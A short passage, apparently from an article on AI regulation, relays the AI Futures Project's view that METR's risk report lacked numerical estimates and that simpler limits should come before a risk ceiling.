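A regulator would currently have little basis for calculating a pass-through. The AI Futures Project pointed out in August that METR's existing risk report on AI companies contained no numerical risk estimates, which a risk ceiling would require. The project therefore recommends starting with simpler limits, which it thinks the government could impose almost immediately, and moving to a risk ceiling only once competent assessors exist.
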